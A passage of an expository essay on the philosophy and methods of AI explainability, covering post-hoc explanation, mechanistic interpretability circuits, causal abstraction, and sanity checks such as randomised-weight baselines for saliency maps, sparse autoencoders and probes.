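*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) proposes what Oh calls bounded factivity, a standard meant to require truth but not a complete account. Under this standard, a post-hoc account can provide scientific understanding if scientists acknowledge where it simplifies and test what it implies. Philosophers disagree about what the simplifications contribute. Catherine Elgin holds that a simplified model can provide genuine understanding even though it is false. Insa Lawler holds that such a model is only a means of reaching understanding, and that the understanding itself must be true. The restricted claim about debts of up to 2 units would satisfy both views.

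Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue. Research on the disease has centred on beta cells, which produce insulin. The best network relied instead on two other cell types and on nerve tissue. The attributions also led the researchers to measure how far fat cells were from the islets, the clusters of cells that produce hormones. After allowing for age, sex and body mass index, they found that the islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. They proposed that signals from the fat cells might affect the islets.

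The result is valuable, but it doesn't show that the attributions explained the network. The distances would be the same even if the attributions were wrong about what the network used. The researchers used the attributions to decide where to look, and their measurements then supported a claim about tissue.

Oh also replies to Rudin that an interpretable model simplifies the world just as a post-hoc account simplifies a model, and sees no reason to accept one simplification and reject the other. This is reasonable for a scientist who is studying the pancreas and will test the results, but it doesn't help the refused applicant, who is asking about the lender's model. If the lender uses the formula, the formula is the model that produced the refusal, so no simplified account of it is needed. Oh limits the defence to scientific uses and admits that bounded factivity still lacks measurable criteria.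 Without them, a scientist can acknowledge that an account has limits but can't tell whether a particular claim falls within them.

### Is the explanation about the model or the world?

The claim about pancreatic tissue and the complaint about a lender's model have different subjects. Sullivan separates questions about how an explanation represents a model from questions about how a model represents the world, and counterfactuals show why the separation matters. The loan formula would approve an applicant with an income of 1.3 and a debt of 1. This is true of the formula, but it may be bad advice. Suppose the applicant gets the extra income from a second job and borrows 0.1 to buy a car for the commute. The new score is

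2 × 1.3 − 3 × 1.1 + 0.5 = −0.2,

so the lender refuses again. An account of the model can treat income and debt as independent if the model does, but advice to the applicant has to take account of how they affect each other in real life.

Scientists who explain their models usually want to learn about the world. They train a network that predicts well, find out which inputs it uses, and conclude that those inputs matter in nature. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that the conclusion doesn't follow, even if the predictions and the explanation are perfect. They write the chain as

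f ← h* ← g*,

where f is the phenomenon, h* is a model that approximates it, and g* is an explanation that approximates the model. Reliability compares the model's predictions with real outcomes. Faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither comparison uses any information about the phenomenon's structure, meaning its causes or mechanisms. Combining the two therefore can't show that the model works as the phenomenon does.

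They support this with three cases, in each of which the model agrees with the phenomenon more than in the last. In the first, which is real, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and the networks predicted well on images held back from training. Heatmaps showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the image and on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. A further test confirmed that the markers mattered, since swapping one between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so features of the source predicted the diagnosis. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The heatmaps had highlighted the markers in the same way as cloudy areas of lung, and only someone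 who knew about X-rays could tell that the markers had nothing to do with the disease.

In the second case, the misleading feature predicts the disease in every population that researchers can test. Oh and Jin suggest that how patients are positioned for the X-ray might be such a feature. A network that relies on posture would then make the same predictions on all the available data as one that relies on signs of disease, so collecting more data of the same kind couldn't separate them. To tell the networks apart, researchers would have to add signs of disease to an image without changing the posture, or find a hospital that positions everyone alike. Either test would require them to know something about the disease or the hospital already.

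A faithful explanation is more useful here than Oh and Jin's emphasis suggests. It would show that one network relies on posture and the other on lung tissue, although their predictions are identical. A radiologist would immediately be suspicious of the reliance on posture. But that suspicion comes from the radiologist's training, and this supports Oh and Jin's conclusion.

The third case removes misleading features and supposes that the model matches the phenomenon on every possible input. Even then, the two may work differently. For example, √(x²) equals the larger of x and −x for every number x, but the first calculation squares the number and takes a root, while the second compares two numbers. Suppose a phenomenon works by comparison, and a scientist's model happens to do the same. A faithful explanation of the model will lead the scientist to a true belief about the phenomenon. If the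 model had used squaring instead, its predictions would have been just as good and the explanation just as faithful, but the belief would have been false. Oh and Jin conclude that the scientist with the true belief was lucky and doesn't have knowledge.

One reply is to allow only models that fit what scientists already believe about the causes. A faithful explanation of such a model might well describe the real structure. Oh and Jin answer that the structure then comes from the scientists' assumptions, not from the two checks. The assumptions also leave some details open, so a network that has to go through the right intermediate steps can still carry out each step in different ways.

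The argument also applies to models that are explainable by design. Anyone can read the weight of −3 in the loan formula without error, and the formula may predict repayment well, but the weight doesn't show how debt leads people to default. Similarly, PREDICT's higher risk estimate for patients on blood pressure medication doesn't mean that the medication causes cardiovascular disease. Explainability by design removes Rudin's worry about whether an explanation fits the model, but it doesn't help establish whether the model describes how the world works.

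Different structures can always produce the same behaviour, so Oh and Jin say that inferring hidden structure from observed behaviour needs other evidence, such as an established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. Their argument doesn't rule out the similar inferences made in other sciences. They point out that careful scientists already look for such evidence before publishing a claim about a mechanism.

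### How it could work and how it does work

Sullivan had described what such evidence achieves in a 2022 paper on understanding from machine learning, which Oh discusses, as do Oh and Jin. A how-possibly explanation identifies something that could produce a phenomenon, and a how-actually explanation identifies what does produce it. One of her examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which shows how people's preferences about their neighbours could divide a city. The model explains how a real city became segregated only if there is evidence that people there acted on those preferences.

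Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty. By Oh's summary, she thinks it limits what people can learn about the world from a network more than opacity does. Scientists need enough good evidence connecting what the network has learned to real causes, but they don't need to know everything about how it works. In later work, she argued that a network can be useful even if its workings don't resemble the phenomenon, as long as scientists can translate facts about the network into claims about the world. Oh and Jin take this as support for their argument, because the translation has to come from outside the network.

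They accept that explanations of reliable models can suggest how-possibly explanations, but hold that even these need some outside support. A list of the inputs that a network uses doesn't distinguish plausible causes from accidents of the training data. The proposal about fat cells near the islets has that support, since the researchers measured the distances and the proposed effect is biologically plausible. But the distances could also be shorter because diabetes changed the tissue, or because something else caused both the diabetes and the shorter distances. The proposal will remain a how-possibly explanation until an experiment shows that signals from fat cells impair the islets.

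## Are the circuits found inside a network mechanistic explanations?

Researchers have to experiment on tissue to find out how fat cells affect the pancreas, but they can experiment on a network to find out how it recognises diabetes in images of that tissue. They can read every weight, change any value during a run and repeat the run exactly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use this access to look for the parts and operations that produce a trained network's behaviour. Many of their results are circuits, and the field's name suggests that a circuit explains a network much as neurotransmitters and receptors explain how one neuron signals to another.

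### What a circuit claim says

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides a claim about a circuit into a "where" and a "what". The "where" is a subset of the network's neurons and connections that links inputs to an output. The "what" is an algorithm, with a mapping from the neurons' activity to the values of the algorithm's variables. For example, in a network that recognises rectangles, some neurons might detect edges, others might detect right angles, and a last step might check that there are four right angles.

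In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah and colleagues found a curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. For each neuron, the researchers generated an image that activates it as strongly as possible. They used these images to sort the neurons into families that respond to similar things, such as lines, colour contrasts or curves. Then they traced the connections of the curve neurons back towards the input and found that the network builds lines out of simpler patterns, and curves out of lines and rougher curves.

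The researchers tested whether the curve neurons responded only to a few particular curved objects by showing the network artificial curves. The neurons responded to these curves whatever their colour or fill. One researcher also built a curve detector with the same structure by setting its weights by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did.

This account meets the new mechanists' requirements. Its parts are families of neurons, its activities are their responses to patterns, and its organisation is the order of the layers and the weights between them. The activities are the most doubtful of the three, because every neuron does similar arithmetic and researchers add descriptions such as "detects curves". Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from Jacqueline Harding for deciding whether such a description is justified. The activity must carry information about curves,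 and the network must use that information. It must also be possible to make the network respond to something else as if it were a curve by inserting the activity that a curve normally produces.

### Strategies from the life sciences

Kästner and Crook argue that most research on explainable AI follows a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers develop separate methods and match each to a situation where it helps. They accept that LIME and counterfactuals answer particular questions well, but argue that no collection of such answers shows how a whole system works or what it will do in new situations.

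One of their examples is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A heatmap could highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers found neurons in the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these neurons can predict that other labels will fool CLIP too.

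Kästner and Crook therefore recommend that researchers study complex networks as biologists study organisms. Biologists break a capacity down into simpler functions (decomposition), assign each function to a part (localisation) and put the parts back together to see whether they produce the capacity (recomposition). The handmade curve detector is an example of recomposition.

Critics may reply that this is hopeless for a model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Kästner and Crook answer that the same patterns recur throughout a network and that useful descriptions needn't go down to single parameters. Critics may also object that biologists still don't understand the brain. But neuroscientists, unlike researchers who study artificial networks, don't have a complete list of the connections and can't run any experiment they like. Kästner and Crook concede that the work is slow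 and expensive, and may be worth doing only when the stakes are high.

Their evidence supports the strategy better for single components than for whole systems. Knowing how InceptionV1 detects curves doesn't explain how it distinguishes a wolf from a husky. None of their examples combines the components into an account of everything a network does.

### Four conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the explanations it seeks, which must meet four conditions:

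- **Model-level:** the explanation is about the network, not a larger system that uses it. A chatbot that runs a network many times and searches the web is a system, and someone who reads its written reasoning is explaining the system.
- **Ontic:** the things it mentions are real. Someone might say that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed a pen off a desk. This gives a chain of causes, but there is no aether.
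- **Causal-mechanistic:** it goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "Metals expand when heated" explains a rod's expansion by a law. A mechanistic explanation would be that the atoms vibrate more when heated, which increases the average distance between them.
- **Falsifiable:** some possible result would show that it is wrong.

The third condition also excludes correlations, such as the one between shark attacks and ice cream sales, and purposes, such as what the heart is for. "Ontic" has a weaker meaning here than in Craver's work, because the explanation only has to refer to real things, not be the mechanism itself.

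The curve circuit seems to meet all four conditions. For instance, the claim about it would have been wrong if the neurons had ignored artificial curves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count such work as a third kind of interpretability, neither by design nor post-hoc, because it uncovers structure that is already in the network. A circuit is still a post-hoc explanation in the ordinary sense, since researchers use separate methods to find it after training. The four conditions determine only what kind of explanation a circuit claim offers, so researchers need another test to find out whether the claim is true.

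### Swapping a value between two runs

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that it adds the first two first. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses this example to explain a test called an interchange intervention. The hypothesis is that the network follows the algorithm

S = x + y
output = S + z.

The researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, for which S should be 9, and records the activity at the place that is supposed to hold S. The researcher then runs the network on 1, 2 and 3. Normally S would be 3 and the output 6, but the researcher replaces the activity at that place with the recorded activity. If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 9 and 3 and outputs 12.

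An output of 12 doesn't distinguish the hypothesis that the place holds x + y from two others. If the place held y + z, the recorded value would be 11, and the output would be 1 + 11 = 12. If it held x + z, the output would be 10 + 2 = 12. All three hypotheses predict the same output because 4, 5 and 6 are each 3 larger than 1, 2 and 3, respectively. With 4, 6 and 8 in place of 4, 5 and 6, the predicted output would be 13 for x + y, 15 for y + z and 14 for x + z.

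Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of pairs for which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If the algorithm and the network respond alike to all corresponding interventions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, uses the accuracy to measure how closely an algorithm approximates this ideal. Real networks may not fit any simple algorithm perfectly. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates this problem with GPT-2 small, an early language model, adding three numbers from 1 to 10. The candidate algorithms include one for each pair of numbers that the model might add first.

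This applies Woodward's idea of explanation inside the network, with interventions on intermediate values instead of inputs.

### The same outputs by different steps

The three ways of adding always give the same total, so nobody could tell them apart without interventions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an account behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer. A common test for circuits measures only behavioural faithfulness. Researchers remove everything outside the circuit and check whether the circuit alone still gives the network's outputs.

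A good explanation must do more than match every step of a network's computation. A complete record of one run matches the network perfectly, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it neither concise nor illuminating. They want an account that compresses the network's workings into something people can understand.

They also argue that a trained network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, stated in terms of the structure it has learned, and that this explanation is unique. They adapt an argument for scientific realism, which says that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Similarly, an account that correctly predicts the activity in every layer would be an astonishing coincidence if the network worked quite differently. This is a good reason to think a very successful account is roughly right, but it doesn't show that only one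 account can succeed.

### How many explanations fit one small network?

The exclusive-or of two inputs, A and B, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One can compute it as "either but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The two methods always agree on the output but use different intermediate values:

| A | B | Either | Both | A without B | B without A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
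| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An intervention can tell the methods apart if one knows where each value is stored. Suppose A and B are both 1. Replacing "both" with its value from the top row, 0, changes the output from 0 to 1. Replacing "B without A" with its value from the top row changes nothing. But in a trained network, nobody knows beforehand which neurons hold which value, so researchers have to search for neurons that behave as an algorithm predicts.

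Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute exclusive-or. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly without the rest of the network. They could interpret each circuit as a combination of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. They also started with two algorithms and searched for neurons that matched them. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

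As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced these numbers, but the reduction stopped being significant after four functions. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

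These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another exclusive-or network. One neuron in it is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1 and least active when both are 1. Since the method allows only two values per neuron, a researcher must choose a dividing line within this range. The neuron computes "not both" if the line is low and "neither" if it is high. Both are rough descriptions of the same graded response. Some other interpretations differ only in how the output neuron would treat a pair of values it never receives in normal use. Researchers could decide between those interpretations by forcing that pair on the neuron.

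Other differences are harder to dismiss. Some perfect mappings place the same algorithm in different neurons, and both candidate algorithms passed the interchange test. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are far simpler than language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks should show why.

### When the mapping does the work

A variable such as S may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often need a mapping that recovers it from their combined activity. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a widely used way to search for one. The mapping is linear, like viewing the activity from a different angle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of addition in the language model Llama, uses the same kind of mapping.

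The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require mappings to be linear, however. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction on the mapping, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. No layer loses any information about the input.
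3. Some pattern of activity in each layer can produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The second assumption means that every input produces a distinct pattern of activity. Roughly, a complicated enough mapping can identify the input from this pattern, compute what the algorithm would do, and produce new activity that makes the network give the right output. The mapping then does the calculation that the researcher attributes to the network.

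Sutter and colleagues tested this on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The language model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to pick the answer. With a non-linear mapping, it reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia language models whose weights were still random. These models couldn't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover this result. But the mappings failed on names that weren't in their training data. A linear mapping came close to perfect accuracy only on a fully trained model that could do the task.

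Kitcher made a similar objection to van Fraassen's account of explanation, which puts no limits on relevance and so allows any truth to explain any other. Researchers can avoid the problem here by allowing only linear mappings. But then they have to assume that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts aren't stored that way. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be. Testing a mapping on new inputs and on an untrained network at least exposes the worst cases.

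### Shorter explanations and shared ones

One way to choose among rival explanations is to prefer the simplest. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) require an explanation to be compositional, so that descriptions of the parts combine into a description of the whole, and faithful to each part it explains, not just to the final output. Among explanations that are faithful enough, they prefer the simplest, meaning the one that takes the least information to state.

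They propose rewriting the network as simpler parts that together compute the same function, rather than assuming that neurons or layers are the right parts. For example, if a model identifies animals and their colours with components that seem entangled, the rewritten version might have one component for the animal and another for the colour. The rewriting improves the explanation only if it simplifies the description of the parts more than it makes them harder to interpret.

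Which explanation is shortest depends on the vocabulary, though. With only "and", "or" and "not", exclusive-or takes four operations as "either but not both" and five as "A without B, or B without A". If "without" counts as a single operation, both take three. Gauderis and colleagues accept that an explanation's length depends partly on what the reader already understands. Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the circuit with the fewest parts, but found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubted that an entirely different explanation should be rejected for having one extra neuron.

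Another proposal avoids choosing a single description. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They can then test whether two networks work in the same way without first working out how either does. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect the behaviour in question, then check whether the variants' internal activity is more like that of the network they came from than that of the other network. If it isn't, the two networks probably share an interpretation.

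They first tried this on networks whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted duplicates. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, and nearly all of the networks' answers were correct. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01.

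Sun and Toneva then compared language models on sentences like the one about the mango. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models another. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to a much larger one. But they can't learn from the score what the shared algorithm is, and Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that others had already found when they made the variants of the language models.

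### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's. The two use different basic quantities but make the same predictions, and few people conclude that neither explains anything. Méloux and colleagues mention this example and suggest that a pragmatist could accept several explanations of a network as long as each helps people predict or control it.

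On Woodward's account, it matters whether the rival explanations disagree about any intervention. If two explanations predict the same result for every possible change to the network, they cannot differ about what depends on what. If they disagree about a change that nobody has tried, at most one of them is right, and the researcher has found only a how-possibly explanation. A researcher who swaps in activity from 4, 5 and 6 and gets an output of 12 is in this position, and should choose a better pair of inputs rather than conclude that the network has no mechanism.

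Many of the remaining rival explanations describe the network at different levels of detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. The exclusive-or neuron with three levels of activity is an example. "Not both" and "neither" are rival readings only if a researcher insists that the neuron has two states, and a finer description includes both readings.

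A circuit can therefore be a mechanistic explanation without being unique, but researchers shouldn't call it "the circuit" for a behaviour without qualification. They need to state the level of detail, the inputs covered and the mappings allowed, and their claim needs to hold up under interventions on inputs they didn't use to find the circuit. The curve circuit comes close to this standard at the level of families of neurons. Franklin-Hall asked mechanists for a principle that picks out the right parts. Stating the level of detail doesn't fully answer her, but it lets other researchers challenge the choice. The level can also vary with the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a rough account may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system would need a much more precise one.

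## Why does a theory of explanation need experiments?

A claim about a circuit can name parts, activities and an order of steps, and still be false of the network it describes. Similarly, a definition of feature attribution specifies what the scores in a heatmap should mean, but it can't establish whether a particular program's scores depend on anything the network learned, or whether a loan officer who reads them will make better decisions. Researchers have to test these things by experiment.

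### Randomising the weights

In the 2010s, researchers often judged saliency maps, or heatmaps of photographs, by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* why this was risky. They ran photographs through an edge detector, which outlines objects without access to any classifier. Its output looked strikingly like the saliency maps that some popular methods produced for a trained network.

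They proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output to the input, and recomputed the heatmap at each stage. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that reflects the learning should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than guessing on new images. A heatmap that reflects how images relate to their labels should differ between this network and a properly trained one.

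Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on its way back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmap no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. It therefore can't show what a network has learned, at least on such images. Adebayo and colleagues use the example of CT scans to argue that if an explanation stays the same when diagnoses are assigned at random, it doesn't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

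Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After researchers randomised several blocks of a model's layers, people could still make out a bird in the map, although the correlation between the old and new signed scores had fallen to zero almost immediately. A simpler method, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, helps to explain this. Suppose a linear model has weights 2, −3, 1 and −1, and an image has four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1. The scores are 0, 0, 1 and −1. With random weights of −1, 4, −2 and 3, they become 0, 0, −2 and 3. The signs have reversed, but both maps are blank wherever the image is blank, so both show its outline.

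The test is less informative when an image contains a single object, such as a bird, because the heatmaps for a trained and a random network may both outline the bird when there is little else to outline. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted whichever object determined the label, and its heatmaps looked different from those for a random network, so it passed the test, as plain gradients did. The 2018 result therefore shows that guided backpropagation can be insensitive to the weights, but not that it always is.

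### Random baselines for language models

Researchers have since applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into features. They often evaluate a feature by having a language model describe what activates it, then checking how well the description identifies other examples that activate it. High scores suggest that people can understand the features. Many researchers have also taken high scores as a sign that the autoencoder found what the network learned.

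Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested that inference in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on versions with random weights. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored relatively low in the smallest.

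A random network can produce interpretable features because it still responds to each word consistently. A feature that is active only on the word "serendipitous" is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing about the word. Heap and colleagues included a control that removed this consistency by giving every occurrence of a word new random numbers, and its scores fell almost to chance. They also found that features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words in trained models, but mostly remained tied to one word or a few in random models. The usual scores don't measure this difference, so they can't show that a feature reflects learned computation.

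Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder rather than the language model. They first used artificial data in which each sample combined about 20 of 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. But three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the best recovered 43%. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the features that produced the data.

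They then trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on the activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines which features are active, and a decoder, which stores each feature's direction in the network's activity. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another did the same for the encoder. A third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, let training adjust the decoder's directions but kept them close to their random starting points.

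One test was whether editing features could change a single fact. When the researchers replaced the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", the model was supposed to place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. For one design, fully trained autoencoders scored about 0.72–0.74 at most settings, and the soft-frozen baseline scored as well or better. Another test was whether one feature could identify a concept such as positive sentiment. An autoencoder with a completely random decoder scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one, where guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

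Their summary, that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders, is too strong for the two that were properly frozen. At one setting, a trained autoencoder reproduced 85% of the variation in Gemma's activity, compared with 58% and 60% for the frozen ones. On the editing test, the frozen decoder scored only 0.57–0.62. The closest matches mostly came from the soft-frozen baseline, which is far from random. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, so each final direction could be

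0.8 × (random direction) + 0.6 × (a perpendicular direction chosen by training).

That leaves a lot of room for learning, and the encoder could learn freely. The experiment shows that features can score well without moving far from where they started, but not that random features are as good as learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluations, not sparse autoencoders as such.

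### A dead salmon and a hundred random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a method finds an explanation in a system known not to contain one. Its examples include the exhaustive searches by Méloux and colleagues, which found incompatible circuits and algorithms even in random networks.

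The proposed safeguard is a statistical test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to B random versions of it, count the k random versions that score at least as well, and calculate

p = (1 + k) ÷ (B + 1).

If none of 100 random networks does as well as the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 30 of them do, p is about 0.31, and the score is no evidence that training produced what the method found.

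The paper tries this on probes, the small classifiers that detect information in a network's activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised versions.

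In a third experiment, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of a small Pythia model. Probes on the word embeddings, the numbers that represent words before the first layer, already explained about 45% of the variation in location. When the embeddings were passed through layers with random weights, probes still explained about 38%. Probes did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones, so the model builds up some representation of space. But someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have thought the layers added information that was already in the embeddings.

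The choice of control determines what an experiment tests. The BERT experiments randomised the whole model, which tests whether training made any difference. The Pythia experiment kept the trained embeddings and randomised the layers above them, which tests whether those layers added anything to the embeddings.

Sometimes a different intervention is more useful than a control. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher tests circuits only by removing what lies outside them, A alone, B alone and the pair all pass, because the output stays correct when either unit is removed. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are equally small. But if the researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the output becomes 1, which shows that B alone doesn't fully explain the output. Setting B to 1 instead shows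 that A alone doesn't either. This works because the network is tiny and the researcher knows which units to change.

### What people ask for and what helps them

None of these experiments involves a person trying to understand anything. The best-known attempt to bring in research on people is the computer scientist Tim Miller's review of work in philosophy, cognitive science and social psychology. Wong, Schaeken and Vennekens, in *On the importance of experimental psychology for explainable artificial intelligence*, summarise its four main conclusions. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else. They are biased in which causes they select. They explain things to one another as part of a social exchange. They care more about causes than about probabilities.

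The first conclusion supports van Fraassen's claim that why-questions have a contrast class. The last fits badly with Hempel's statistical account. A refused loan applicant who hears that 90% of similar borrowers default will probably still ask what about them makes default likely. However, these findings are about what people ask for and accept, so they don't show that a biased selection of causes is a good explanation or that a probability never is.

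Wong and colleagues describe later research by Kirfel and others, which found that listeners routinely learn more from a cited cause than that it was a cause. They can also infer how normal the cause was and how it combined with others. If a lender tells an applicant, "We refused you because of your debt," the applicant may conclude that the debt is unusually large. That doesn't follow from the lender's formula, which would also refuse someone with an average debt and a low enough income. Only a study of listeners would show how often people draw such conclusions.

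Wong and colleagues also suggest that people may hold a machine's explanations to the standards they apply to human ones. If they do, that would favor Zerilli's proposal to explain networks by reasons, but such explanations could also encourage people to expect intentions that the network doesn't have.

Wong and colleagues trace experimental psychology partly to a dispute at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, where an assistant recorded stars crossing a marker in a telescope at systematically different times from the Astronomer Royal. This led to the discovery that each observer has a consistent bias. Just as examining the telescope would not have revealed that bias, examining an explanation method will not reveal how readers misread its explanations.

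In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguished three levels at which researchers can evaluate interpretability:

- **Application-grounded:** the intended users do the real task. Loan officers could assess actual applications with and without explanations, and researchers could compare how many of the loans were repaid.
- **Human-grounded:** people, often without special training, do a simplified task, such as predicting what a model will decide.
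- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part, and researchers measure a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of inputs a model uses.

The first level is the most convincing and the most expensive. The third is cheap, but a stand-in is informative only if someone has shown that it correlates with better performance by people. The number of inputs can be a misleading stand-in, since showing people the two-input formula for apartment prices didn't help them notice the model's mistakes.

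Even with human participants, the result depends on what researchers measure. If van der Waa and colleagues had only asked people whether they liked the rules, they could have missed that the rules didn't help anyone predict the system's advice. The benefit can also be small when researchers measure performance. In the 2025 experiment on bicycle demand, the gap between the transparent and opaque models was only about 0.15 standard deviations. That experiment compared models rather than post-hoc explanations, so it doesn't show what effect a heatmap or a counterfactual would have had on the same people.

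### Making the explanation risk something

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that explanation methods can help scientists understand the world if they treat a method's output as the start of a hypothesis and test that hypothesis like any other.

They use scurvy to show what explanation is good for. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed in a controlled trial that lemons cured it. But for more than a hundred years the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. People had boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. The discovery of vitamin C explained the failures and led to a cheap synthetic remedy. Before that, sailors had a reliable prediction that lemons work, but without an explanation they didn't know what they could safely change.

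Boge and Mosig think many machine-learned models are like Lind's lemons. AlphaFold2 predicts the structures of proteins very well, and much evidence connects its predictions with real proteins. But it doesn't give a mechanism for how proteins fold. Boge and Mosig therefore doubt that Sullivan's condition, good evidence linking a model to its target, is enough for understanding. Scientists also need to find out what the model has learned from the data.

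Researchers can sometimes test an explanation without knowing how the model works. Particle physicists trained a network to separate signals from background noise and suspected that it had learned certain physical quantities. Adding those quantities to its training data hardly improved its performance, while statistically removing them ruined it. The experiments showed what information the network used, but not how it stored or combined that information.

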